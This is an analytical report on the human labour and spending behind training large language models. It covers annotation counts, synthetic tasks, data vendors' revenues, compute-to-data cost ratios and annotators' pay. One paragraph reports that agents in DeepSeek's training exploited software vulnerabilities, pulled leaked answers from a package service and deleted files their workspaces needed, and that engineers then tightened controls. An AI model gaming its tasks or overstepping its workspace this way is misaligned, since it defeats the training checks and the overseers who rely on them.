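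Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combined both kinds of data. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large-scale process for generating agent data, followed by reinforcement learning in real and synthetic workspaces. According to a separate summary with the same title, the model also judged its own answers to open-ended requests. Moonshot first fine-tuned it on public and in-house preference data, and the model then compared pairs of its answers against several sets of rubrics, one of which came from human annotators.

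DeepSeek made a similar change between V3.2 and V4. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping the usual reward model, which requires extensive human annotation. Instead, V4 itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judgement and its answers. DeepSeek reports better performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

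"Minimal" could mean a few hundred annotations or tens of thousands. The description still implies that a model can apply its reasoning to judgements that people once had to make one at a time. The weak version would predict that a larger model saves labour in this way. But a model that judges its own answers may miss its own mistakes, which is a reason to keep some human judgements.

DeepSeek drew V3.2's agent tasks mainly from the internet and from models. With V4.1-Flash, it began to make more use of people's everyday work. It encouraged employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their jobs and, if they wished, to share their sessions and comments. DeepSeek built imitations of the software used in these sessions and turned many of the reported failures into practice tasks. It also used employees' and partners' programming sessions, especially complex ones and those where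 the model did badly.

An ordinary programming session is a by-product of someone's job, while a failure report that an employee writes to help improve the model is closer to commissioned labour. Neither would appear on a data vendor's invoice, so a developer could rely more on people while buying less from vendors.

Automated tasks also require engineering by staff. DeepSeek's system for running agents had to support hundreds of thousands of simultaneous workspaces for V4 and millions for V4.1. During training, agents exploited software vulnerabilities, obtained leaked answers from a service that distributes software packages, and deleted files that their workspaces needed. DeepSeek's engineers responded by tightening controls on files and network access. This takes little labour per task when millions of workspaces share the same controls, but the engineers who do it are highly skilled.

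### The figures side by side

The table below collects the main published figures. A dash means the table contains no figure, though the developer may still have used such data.

| Report | Year | Human demonstrations | Human rankings or ratings | Synthetic data | Practice tasks and workspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 comparisons | – | – |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | 2024 | About 10,000 | About 10,000 items | Over 98% of post-training examples | – |
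| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 2024 | New examples each round | New rankings each round | Examples from the latest models each round | – |
| *Nemotron-H* | 2025 | – | – | Over 1.8 trillion pretraining tokens from web text | – |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 2025 | – | – | Prompts for 64% of agent tasks | 85,267 tasks, including 4,417 in 1,827 synthetic workspaces |
| *GLM-5* | 2026 | Expert answers as a standard for style | – | Terminal and search tasks | Over 10,000 software workspaces and thousands for the terminal |
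| *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* | 2026 | Expert-written tasks in 12 fields | – | Tasks from over 20 parallel agents | Over 100,000 converted terminal tasks |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 2026 | – | "Minimal" human annotations | – | – |

Developers of closed models have published less data for such a table. The training summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic, described earlier, give no hours, pay or headcounts.

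### Why the counts are hard to compare

The choice of unit can greatly change a comparison of ranking work. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons between pairs of answers for Llama 2. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine ranked answers, so its rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Measured in pairs, Meta's total was between 1.2 and 7 times as large, whereas dividing Meta's comparisons by InstructGPT's prompts gives a ratio of 43.

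Some comparisons also contain much more information than others. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Guessing would give 50%. If a model's answers become more alike as it improves, later comparisons may improve it much less than earlier ones did.

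Practice tasks vary even more. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) examined how many turns of interaction terminal tasks require, and developed a way to generate longer ones automatically. The new tasks had a median of 45 turns, compared with 5 to 9 in existing synthetic datasets. The paper also compared old and new tasks in 35 shared workspaces. The old task could take as little as one turn in 26 of them, while every new task required at least 20. A collection of 100,000 short tasks could therefore offer much less practice than a smaller collection of long ones.

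Each new task cost about $1.08 to generate, excluding evaluation, whereas Barber and Denain's respondents mostly put the price of an RL task at $200 to $2,000. The $1.08 tasks started from existing workspaces, so the prices cover different work. But they show why a developer can report a huge increase in tasks with hardly any increase in human labour.

The reverse can also happen, because one expert task may take as long as hundreds of comparisons. If each of Llama 2's comparisons took an annotator three minutes, all of them together would have taken about 71,000 hours. If an expert needs 40 hours to write and test one difficult agent task, the same time would produce about 1,800 tasks. Replacing all of the comparisons with those tasks would cut the number of human-made items 800-fold but leave the hours unchanged, and the wage bill would probably rise.

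Counts of the human data that developers commission also leave out the labour behind borrowed models. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, developers turned proofs from research papers into machine-learning tasks that a program can score. The agents that built and solved these tasks ran on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2 (*Kimi K3*, 2026). The developers recorded the agents' work for training. Any human data that helped Kimi K3 do this work would be missing from a count of what K2-Horizon's developers commissioned.

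Another part of the same project turns technical documents into simulators where a model can experiment, for example by testing a chemical process before changing its settings. One agent designs the actions and scoring rules, and another writes the code. The developers keep a task only if a strategy that uses the information available to the model does better than acting at random or doing nothing. This test can reject pointless tasks without a human judge, but it can't show that a simulated chemical plant behaves like a real one.

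Reports on open-weight models may understate how much human labour the strongest models need. Developers who are behind can copy examples from a better model, or use it to judge answers or confirm that a problem has a solution. The developer of the leading model has no better model to use this way, and is also less likely to publish how much human work it used.

The recent reports also describe machine work more precisely than human work. Meta gave an exact count of Llama 2's human-written demonstrations. DeepSeek gave exact counts for V3.2's agent tasks, most of which had prompts written by models, but described V4's human annotations only as "minimal". Without figures for hours or pay, readers can't tell whether people are doing less work or the same amount on fewer, harder tasks.

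## What developers spend on human data, and how it compares with compute

Comparisons, rubrics and practice tasks are hard to add up, but developers pay for all of them in dollars, so spending is the simplest measure of how much human work they buy in total. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), a feature in The Verge, described how OpenAI and Anthropic's need for data had made a few little-known suppliers rich.

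There are no good statistics on what developers pay these suppliers, according to *Feeding the machine*. The known figures come from vendors' announcements, leaked documents and estimates by people in the industry. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suggested in the article that developers prefer to talk about data centres because reliance on human data weakens their pitch to investors. Vendors, however, have a reason to make the market look large, since they are often raising money themselves.

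### Mercor's gross and net revenue

Mercor, a startup founded in 2023, recruits professionals such as lawyers, doctors and programmers to produce training data and grade models' answers. It billed customers $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information. Of this, $559 million (about 91%) came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

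These figures are gross revenue, including what Mercor pays its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information's coverage, reports that about two thirds of revenue goes to contractors. For the half-year, that would be roughly $410 million for contractors and $205 million for Mercor. Gross revenue measures what developers spend, but contractors' pay is a better guide to how much labour developers get for it.

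Spending on human data and the pay that reaches contractors can grow at different rates. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If contractors' pay makes up nearly all the direct costs, customers paid $1.37 for every dollar that reached a contractor in 2025, and $1.49 by mid-2026. Mercor's revenue would then have risen by 9% even if its total pay to contractors had stayed the same.

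Mercor billed $614 million in six months, 70% more than in all of 2025. That puts its 2025 total at about $361 million and means it was billing at 3.4 times its 2025 rate. (茄子 describes the 70% as year-on-year growth, but The Information compares six months with the previous twelve.)

Vendors more often quote a gross revenue run rate, which is one month's billings multiplied by twelve. Mercor's reached $2 billion in June 2026, so it billed about $167 million that month. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced this figure and said it had doubled in four months, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. A run rate can be much higher than a fast-growing company's revenue for the whole year. Foody announced a run rate of $500 million in September 2025, but Mercor billed about $361 million in all of 2025.

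Mercor's payments to contractors offer a rough check on the $2 billion. Outlook Business reports that the company pays them more than $4 million a day. If it pays that much every day of the year and passes on two thirds of its revenue, its revenue run rate is about $2.2 billion. But *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that in May the company disclosed payments of over $14 million a week, and the same calculation gives only $1.1 billion. The May figure may have been out of date or a cautious minimum. Either way, estimates of Mercor's size can differ widely even when they use figures reported only a few weeks apart.

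In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation of October 2025. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which announced the round, says that it included an employee tender. In a tender, staff sell some of their own shares, so Mercor itself may have received less than $750 million. One of the investors was Nvidia, which is also an important customer, according to 周.

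Mercor told investors it expected gross revenue of nearly $69 billion in 2030, with less than a third from foundation-model companies and 57% from large businesses in other industries. A third would be $23 billion, about 20 times the rate at which foundation-model companies were paying Mercor in early 2026. Its near-term forecast was more modest, with the run rate rising 40% in six months to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, after doubling in the previous four months.

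### The other vendors

Two older companies had larger sales than Mercor in 2024. Surge AI reported revenue of $1.2 billion, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), and Scale AI reportedly took in $870 million. Scale expected to more than double its sales to $2 billion in 2025. Scale also sells AI applications and works for governments, so not all of its revenue comes from human data for language models.

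Handshake began as a job site for students and graduates, and started selling AI training data in early 2025. Its run rate passed $150 million in November 2025. The Information, citing two people familiar with Handshake's finances, later reported that the company's gross run rate from AI training was $550 million in January 2026 and nearly $1 billion some months afterwards. The November figure may have excluded contractors' pay, so it is unclear how much of the jump to January was real growth.

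Turing, a former staffing agency, moved into training data after OpenAI approached it in 2022. Labelbox, which makes data-labelling software, launched a service in 2024 that supplies experts. *Feeding the machine* reports that demand for both rose sharply in 2025 but doesn't give their revenue.

The article estimates the whole market at over $10 billion in 2025, based on rough figures from investors and industry insiders. About five companies paid the vast majority of it. The Online Journalism Awards entry for *The invisible labor of AI* seems to attribute the $10 billion to Mercor alone, but Mercor billed less than 4% of that amount in 2025.

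The revenues of the best-known vendors don't add up to $10 billion. If Scale reached its $2 billion and Surge repeated its 2024 sales, the two plus Mercor and Handshake would total less than $4 billion. The rest would have to come from growth at Surge and dozens of smaller suppliers, or the estimate may include developers' in-house teams. It could also be too high. Spending of several billion dollars seems well supported, but $10 billion is much less certain.

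### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned to pay

OpenAI once expected its spending on training data to fall as its models improved, from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, according to internal projections retold in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. "This year" appears to be 2024, because ChatGPT's expected revenue for the year was $3 billion and OpenAI's total revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion. The first figure comes from Siegler's *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, which discusses the same projections, and the second from Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which is based on audited accounts.

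ForkLog reports that OpenAI later planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030, which is 40 times the earlier plan's figure for the end of the decade. The two plans may cover different things, as "training data" could include licences for newspapers and other existing text, while the later plan mentions only experts and environments. Even so, OpenAI had first expected spending to fall by 60% and then expected it to rise eightfold. This is some of the most direct evidence that a leading developer had underestimated how much human data it would want to buy.

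Anthropic managers discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the year after September 2025, according to a report by The Information that Barber and Denain cite. The company's actual spending may have been higher or lower.

The number of items $1 billion buys depends heavily on the kind of item. Copies of websites, where agents practise ordering food or booking a car, often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Five hundred would cost a one-off $10 million, or 1% of OpenAI's $1 billion plan for 2025.

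Rubrics are probably a much larger expense. People in the data industry told The Verge that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a training run, and that experts often spend ten hours or more on one. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, about 14 times as long as all of Llama 2's rankings at three minutes each. If an hour costs $100, they would cost $100 million. Both the hours and the number of rubrics come from people who supply them, so the true total could well be lower, but it would have to be much lower to match Llama 2's.

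Developers can also buy a supplier. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* reports that Google was in talks in August 2026 to pay more than $1.5 billion for the people and technology of Mechanize, a startup of about 35 people that builds coding environments. Patel put the price at close to $2 billion. The terms could still change. Even the lower price is over $40 million per employee, and more than OpenAI planned to spend on experts and environments in all of 2025.

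A price like that mainly reflects skilled staff, technology and the work Google hopes those staff will do later. Counting it as a purchase of human data would greatly exaggerate the labour Google gets in one year, but leaving it out would miss work that Google previously had to buy from outside and would now pay for through salaries.

The table below lists the main figures. Adding them together would count some spending twice, because part of the vendors' revenue comes from developers' budgets.

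| Company | Period | Amount | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Revenue | Press reports |
| Scale AI | 2025 | $2 billion | Expected revenue | Press reports |
| Surge AI | 2024 | $1.2 billion | Revenue | Press reports |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $361 million | Gross revenue | Calculated from leaked documents |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | Gross revenue | Leaked documents |
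| Mercor | June 2026 | $2 billion | Gross run rate | Leaked documents and company statement |
| Handshake | January 2026 | $550 million | Gross run rate, AI training only | Unnamed sources |
| Handshake | Later in 2026 | Nearly $1 billion | Gross run rate, AI training only | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | Apparently 2024 | $500 million | Forecast for training data | Leaked documents |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $1 billion | Plan for experts and RL environments | Press reports |
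| OpenAI | 2030 | $8 billion | Plan for experts and RL environments | Press reports |
| Anthropic | Year from September 2025 | Over $1 billion | Amount discussed for RL environments | Press reports |
| All developers | 2025 | Over $10 billion | Spending on training data | Estimates from investors and insiders |

### Cancelled projects and lost customers

Vendors also lose business, sometimes suddenly. In June 2025, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. Rival developers left Scale because they no longer trusted it to be neutral, and demand at Handshake tripled overnight. Scale laid off staff, though it says its data business has grown every month since the deal, and some major customers have returned.

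In November 2025, a large Meta project at Mercor ended abruptly. Contractors told Forbes that the project's chat group had once had more than 5,000 members, and some of them received an offer to join another project at lower pay. Mercor disputed the reporting, and Foody later said the company had told recruits that the project was temporary. Meta suspended all its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026.

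The largest fall was at Appen, an Australian labelling company that earned 80% of its revenue from five technology firms. Its market value dropped 97%, from over $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million in late 2025.

None of these cases shows that a developer bought less human data overall. Rival developers moved their orders from Scale to other vendors, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor for security reasons. Appen lost its value while its younger competitors grew enormously. The Information has also predicted that the boom for data vendors may soon end, because they have little protection from competition. If that happens, prices and profits could fall while developers use just as much labour.

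Some of the growth at Mercor and Handshake came from customers who left Scale, so their growth overstates the growth of the market.

### Zhu and Kang's estimate for 2024

Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang estimated that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as the compute for training leading models in 2024. Their paper, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, is the best-known comparison of the two costs. They added up the estimated revenues of major labelling vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with the publicly reported compute costs of training six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

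The two totals cover very different ranges of activity. Vendor revenue includes a year of work for every customer, whether the data went into a finished model, an experiment or a test. It can include work unrelated to language models, such as labelling images for self-driving cars. Google was one of Scale's customers, so its purchases count towards the labelling total, but none of the six models is Google's.

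The compute total covers only the final training run of each model. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. Developers run many experiments before they train a model for release, and they abandon some large runs. The labelling total includes human data bought for these experiments and abandoned runs, but the compute total leaves out the compute they used.

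Vendor revenue also understates spending on human data, because it excludes the salaries of employees who write tasks or label data in-house. But these salaries are unlikely to add up to as much as the missing compute, which at OpenAI alone probably cost billions of dollars.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute much of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor and don't expect that growth to continue. Mercor reportedly grew from $1 million to $100 million in annual recurring revenue faster than any company before it.

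The total is unlikely to have grown 88-fold. Scale and Surge alone had about $2.1 billion in revenue in 2024. If their revenue had grown at that rate, they would have taken in only about $24 million between them in 2023, when Scale was already a large business. Taken literally, the two growth figures would also mean that labelling cost less than 5% as much as compute in 2023 and 310% as much in 2024.

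Averaging the companies' separate growth rates could easily produce such a number. Suppose one vendor grows from $400 million to $800 million and another from $1 million to $100 million. Their combined revenue rises 2.2-fold, from $401 million to $900 million. But the first vendor grew twofold and the second a hundredfold, so their average growth is 51-fold. Zhu and Kang do not explain how they combined the companies, so this is only a possible explanation. Whatever the method, the 88-fold figure is a very poor measure of how fast the market grew.

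They also describe two models whose developers published more detail. In both cases, Zhu and Kang assumed that a person would charge $100 to produce each training item:

| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost | $500,000 | $360 |
| Training items | About 140,000 | 600 |
| Data cost at $100 per item | $14 million | $60,000 |
| Data cost divided by compute cost | 28 | 167 |
| Item price at which the two costs are equal | $3.57 | $0.60 |

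MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and SkyRL-SQL is a small project that trained a model to write database queries. Neither compute figure appears to include pretraining, and $360 could not pay for it. The ratios therefore compare the cost of the data with only the cost of compute used after pretraining.

Zhu and Kang note that even if their price per item were ten times too high, data would still cost about 3 times as much as compute in one case study and 17 times as much in the other. But the price could be too high by much more than a factor of ten. MiniMax's report calls its data "carefully selected", which suggests that at least some of it already existed. An existing problem with an answer key may cost a developer almost nothing, and a model can write a practice task for about a dollar. At $1 per item, MiniMax's data would cost $140,000, less than a third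 of the compute. The case studies show that human data would be expensive if people had to write every item from scratch, but they don't show that MiniMax or the SkyRL-SQL team paid that much.

### A price for text that nobody paid for

Kandpal and Raffel make a similar, explicitly hypothetical calculation for pretraining text. Their figure is a replacement cost, the price of having the text written again, so it reflects how much writing went into a model, not how much its developer spent.

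At an assumed wage that is deliberately low, the training text for GPT-4 would have cost 300 times as much as the training run, and the text for DeepSeek-V3 6,000 times as much. These ratios depend on the cost of training as well as the amount of text. If a developer halves its compute bill, the ratio doubles, even though the model has learned from the same human work.

The method's estimate for carefully written text is far too low. It values the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but producing the 15th edition cost $32 million, not counting printing. On the other hand, developers would never pay the full replacement cost of everything they use. Much of the web is repetitive or badly written, so if they had to pay for each page, they would probably buy a small selection and train on it more times.

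Several recent models used text that would have cost over $10 billion at the low rate, so the hypothetical bill for a single model can exceed The Verge's estimate of what the whole industry spent on human data in 2025. The bill would be more than 10% of annual revenue for eight of the ten developers that Kandpal and Raffel examined, and more than 100% for three of them.

This hypothetical bill can also grow without anyone doing more paid work. Training sets were doubling in size about every eight months, according to Epoch AI data that Kandpal and Raffel cite, and each doubling also doubles the replacement cost. Developers pay for some existing text through licences with publishers and companies such as Reddit, but these payments mostly buy the right to use finished work and don't commission new work.

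### Counting the compute for research

Greenblatt's estimate is almost the reverse of Zhu and Kang's. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, he guessed that leading developers spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, but said he didn't know exactly and that the ratio depends on the company. Patel agreed that most of the spending goes to compute, but argued that an input can be essential even if it makes up a small share of the cost.

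OpenAI's accounts provide one check on this guess. The company spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing capacity, as TechSpot reports. If OpenAI spent the $1 billion it had planned to spend on experts and environments, it paid Microsoft about 11 times as much, and counting compute from other suppliers would raise that ratio. Its total R&D spending was about 19 times as much, but that also includes salaries and presumably the human data itself.

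The planned $1 billion may understate what OpenAI spent. If developers spent $10 billion on human data in 2025 and OpenAI was one of five equal buyers, it spent $2 billion. Its payments to Microsoft would still have been about five times as large.

OpenAI forecast that it would spend $32 billion on model training in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. There is no matching figure for human data, but the earlier plan, under which spending rises from $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030, can be used to estimate one roughly. If that spending grows at a constant rate, about 52% a year, it reaches $1.5 billion in 2026, and model training would cost about 21 times as much.

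| Comparison | Compute or R&D | Human data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, final runs of six models, 2024 | – | – | 0.3 to 1 |
| OpenAI, all R&D, 2024 | $7.81 billion | $0.5 billion (forecast) | 16 to 1 |
| OpenAI, R&D payments to Microsoft, 2025 | $10.59 billion | $1 billion (plan) | 11 to 1 |
| OpenAI, R&D payments to Microsoft, 2025 | $10.59 billion | $2 billion (a fifth of the industry estimate) | 5 to 1 |
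| OpenAI, all R&D, 2025 | $19.18 billion | $1 billion (plan) | 19 to 1 |
| OpenAI, model training, 2026 | $32 billion (forecast) | $1.5 billion (interpolated) | 21 to 1 |

The gap between the first row and the others comes mainly from what counts as compute. If Zhu and Kang's ratio applied to OpenAI in 2024, data worth $500 million would imply about $160 million of compute for final training runs, only 2% of that year's R&D budget. Labelling can therefore cost three times as much as the final runs and still be a small part of the total cost of developing a model.

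The broader ratio is better for judging how much developers depend on human labour, because they buy human data for the whole process of research and training. Zhu and Kang's ratio addresses only the cost of the final run, and even for that purpose, the labelling total should include only the data used in that run.

The forecasts don't suggest that labour's share of spending will grow much. OpenAI expected to spend nearly $440 billion on training through 2030. If its spending on experts and environments grew by a steady 52% a year towards $8 billion, it would total about $21 billion over the same five years, and the ratio would again be 21 to 1. But OpenAI's data forecasts have been badly wrong before, and Mercor's and Handshake's billings grew much faster than 52% a year in early 2026. To bring the 2026 ratio down to 10 to 1, OpenAI would have to spend $3.2 billion on human data, more than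 three times its plan for the previous year.

Anthropic's spending is harder to compare because its budget for human data is known only from the discussions about RL environments. Muppidi reports in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* that compute makes up the vast majority of costs at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

OpenAI's spending on human data seems to have doubled from $500 million in 2024 to $1 billion in 2025. Its R&D budget grew about 2.5-fold, so labour's share of the budget fell from 6.4% to 5.2%. That fall is uncertain because the 2024 figure may include licences for existing text. If licences made up half of it, spending on commissioned labour quadrupled and its share rose from 3.2% to 5.2%. Either way, OpenAI's total dependence on human labour rose as it scaled up, because it paid for more work, but that work remained a small part of the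 budget.

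## Who does the work, and how it has changed

A dollar spent on human data can buy a few dozen simple image labels or less than a minute of a lawyer's time, so spending figures are weak evidence of who does the work. Since the early 2010s, much of the demand has moved from crowd workers, who did short tasks for a few cents, to professionals who may spend a whole day on one item. But people still do the older kind of work, some of it now inside companies that advertise their experts.

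### The end of Mechanical Turk

In 2005 Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs that computers couldn't do. A task typically paid a few cents, according to a news report quoted on the blog FlowingData. Thousands of people labelled pictures of cats and dogs there. Dzieza and Field credit the service with making possible the huge datasets that showed, in the early 2010s, that machine learning was viable. Scale AI later organised similar work for self-driving cars, with workers drawing boxes around stop signs and traffic cones.

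In 2018 Amazon tried to reposition Mechanical Turk as a labelling tool for AI training, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. In July 2026 Amazon announced that it would stop taking new customers and that existing ones could continue as usual (Сизов, 2026, *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk*). But the service closed permanently on September 30, as Amazon confirms in *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

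The closure is weak evidence that models have replaced crowd workers, because Amazon gave no reason beyond a routine assessment of its products. The page that announced the closure still listed content moderation and research among the things people do much better than computers. Cheap model-written labels may have reduced demand for crowd workers, but Сизов also quotes a Reddit user who thought the platform had died "years ago", when workers and researchers left because of bots and fraud.

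### Labelling in Kenya for early ChatGPT

Before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI needed to stop the model from producing the violent and abusive language it had learned from the web. It decided to build a second model to detect such language, and training it required labelled examples. Billy Perrigo described how OpenAI obtained them in a January 2023 investigation for TIME.

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total with Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Kenya. About three dozen workers read passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, and labelled them. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had harmed them psychologically.

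OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Perrigo calculated that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 of this after tax, though Sama said they could earn up to $3.74. Even on Sama's figure, less than a third of OpenAI's payment went to the workers who read the passages. Mercor passes on about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

If the workers' account of the quota is right, each labelled passage cost OpenAI 45 to 75 cents. In the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, judging a comment's hostility with GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. The comparison is rough because the passages were longer and more disturbing than most comments, but models have clearly learned to do this kind of work. The Kenyan contracts ended for a different reason. Sama pulled out in early 2022, eight months early, after a separate pilot project in which it collected violent and sexual images for OpenAI.

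### xAI's switch to specialists

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, employs many of its annotators directly, which makes its decisions easier to follow than those of developers that buy through vendors. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 of them, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), which cites Business Insider. The email they received, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, told them that xAI no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". Around the same time, the company announced that it would immediately increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance.

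In early 2026, xAI recruited accountants, scientists and comedians. It then paused hiring specialists, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported in June. Six days later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) put the number of experts on its human data team in the "hundreds". If xAI did expand the specialist team tenfold and has not cut it since, the team must have started with fewer than 100 people.

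This is the clearest case of a developer dropping general work and buying expertise instead. But xAI published no evidence that Grok had learned what the generalists were teaching it. The company may also have wanted to save money or decided that the generalists' data was of little use.

### The expert networks of 2026

Vendors were already turning to professionals in early 2024, when Scale asked Mercor to find 1,200 software engineers because AI developers were trying to teach their chatbots to code. Vendors told Dzieza and Field that software engineering was still the most sought-after field in late 2025, followed by finance and consulting, but that they also received requests for nuclear engineers, animal trainers and woodworkers.

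For a feature in The Verge, republished as *你可能會是下個目標* (2026), Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. They divide it into many steps. One person writes a prompt and a rubric, and another reviews the rubric. Others write the ideal answer, or "golden output", or write out the steps towards it in the voice of a chatbot reasoning through the problem. Some projects accept only "stumpers", prompts that the developer's current model answers incorrectly.

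The most elaborate projects simulate a whole company. Mercor gives a team of consultants, bankers or lawyers email accounts and calendars, and asks them to produce a hundred or more documents for an invented business decision, such as whether a mining company should start building data centres. One worker described spending several 16-hour days writing slide decks, meeting notes and forecasts. A second team then uses the documents to devise tasks that the model fails, and writes rubrics and ideal outputs for those tasks. One simulation was numbered 133, so there may be hundreds.

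A single written answer can also be expensive. In *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Weinberg and Hornstein describe a company that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer questions meant for biology PhDs. One task was to compare laboratory methods for testing many variants of regulatory DNA and make a recommendation for a budget under $50,000. Each answer took about two hours and cost about $200, as much as several thousand tasks on Mechanical Turk.

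Outsiders cannot connect this labour to particular models, so they cannot compare the total hours behind one model with the total behind its successor. Mercor's contracts forbid workers to describe a project in any detail. Managers refer to the developer only as "the client", and workers often don't know whose model they are training.

### Pay and hours

Pay has risen at the top of the market, but much less at the bottom:

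| Work | Date | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk tasks | 2005 to 2026 | A few cents per task | FlowingData |
| Labelling abusive text in Kenya | 2021 to 2022 | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax | TIME |
| Surge AI's contractors | 2025 | About $30 an hour | Dzieza and Field |
| xAI tutors | By September 2025 | Up to $65 an hour | Entrepreneur |
| Tagging Instagram videos through Mercor | November 2025 | $21 an hour, then $16 | *你可能會是下個目標* |
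| PhD-level biology answers | Undated | $100 an hour | Weinberg and Hornstein |

Mercor says its contractors earn $86 an hour on average, and its listings range from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). About 80% of the contractors it hired in 2025 were in the United States. Some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. In a copy of one listing, for someone with experience of securities offerings, Mercor offers $85 to $120 an hour for at least 20 hours a week but warns that projects may end early.

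The union-backed survey of 160 American data workers in Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) gives a very different picture. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, according to the CWA, the parent union. Google's contract search and advertising raters had already won that hourly rate in February 2023, according to *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested* (Alba, 2023).

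Two thirds of the workers in the survey spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones would earn less than $12 an hour, averaged over all 37 hours.

Workers with complaints are probably more likely to answer a union's survey or talk to a reporter, while Mercor has an incentive to advertise its best rates. Business Insider interviewed more than 60 annotators around the world and found, according to a summary by the Ukrainian finance site Minfin, that the work can bring in thousands of dollars a month but is often monotonous and chaotic.

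Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to said that projects became more demanding over time while the pay and the time allowed for each task shrank. This suggests that some kinds of expertise are not very scarce. Many of the writers and designers he met had lost their previous work, in some cases to AI, and had few alternatives. A vendor can't so easily cut the pay of specialist doctors or bankers who have well-paid jobs to return to.

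Simple labelling has survived. Workers on the Meta project that Mercor ended in November 2025 tagged whatever appeared in Instagram videos, and the replacement project offered them the same job for 24% less pay. Another worker listened to slowed-down recordings and marked when each speaker started and stopped. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, told Dzieza and Field that developers still buy the older types of data and that demand for them is "always increasing", though he has an interest in saying so. As developers extend their models to speech and video, they again need labels that people can produce with hardly any training.

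Poor conditions also persist. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, cites reports from 2025 in which workers in the Philippines said they earned less than the legal minimum wage for labelling data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale.

### What 30,000 contractors amount to

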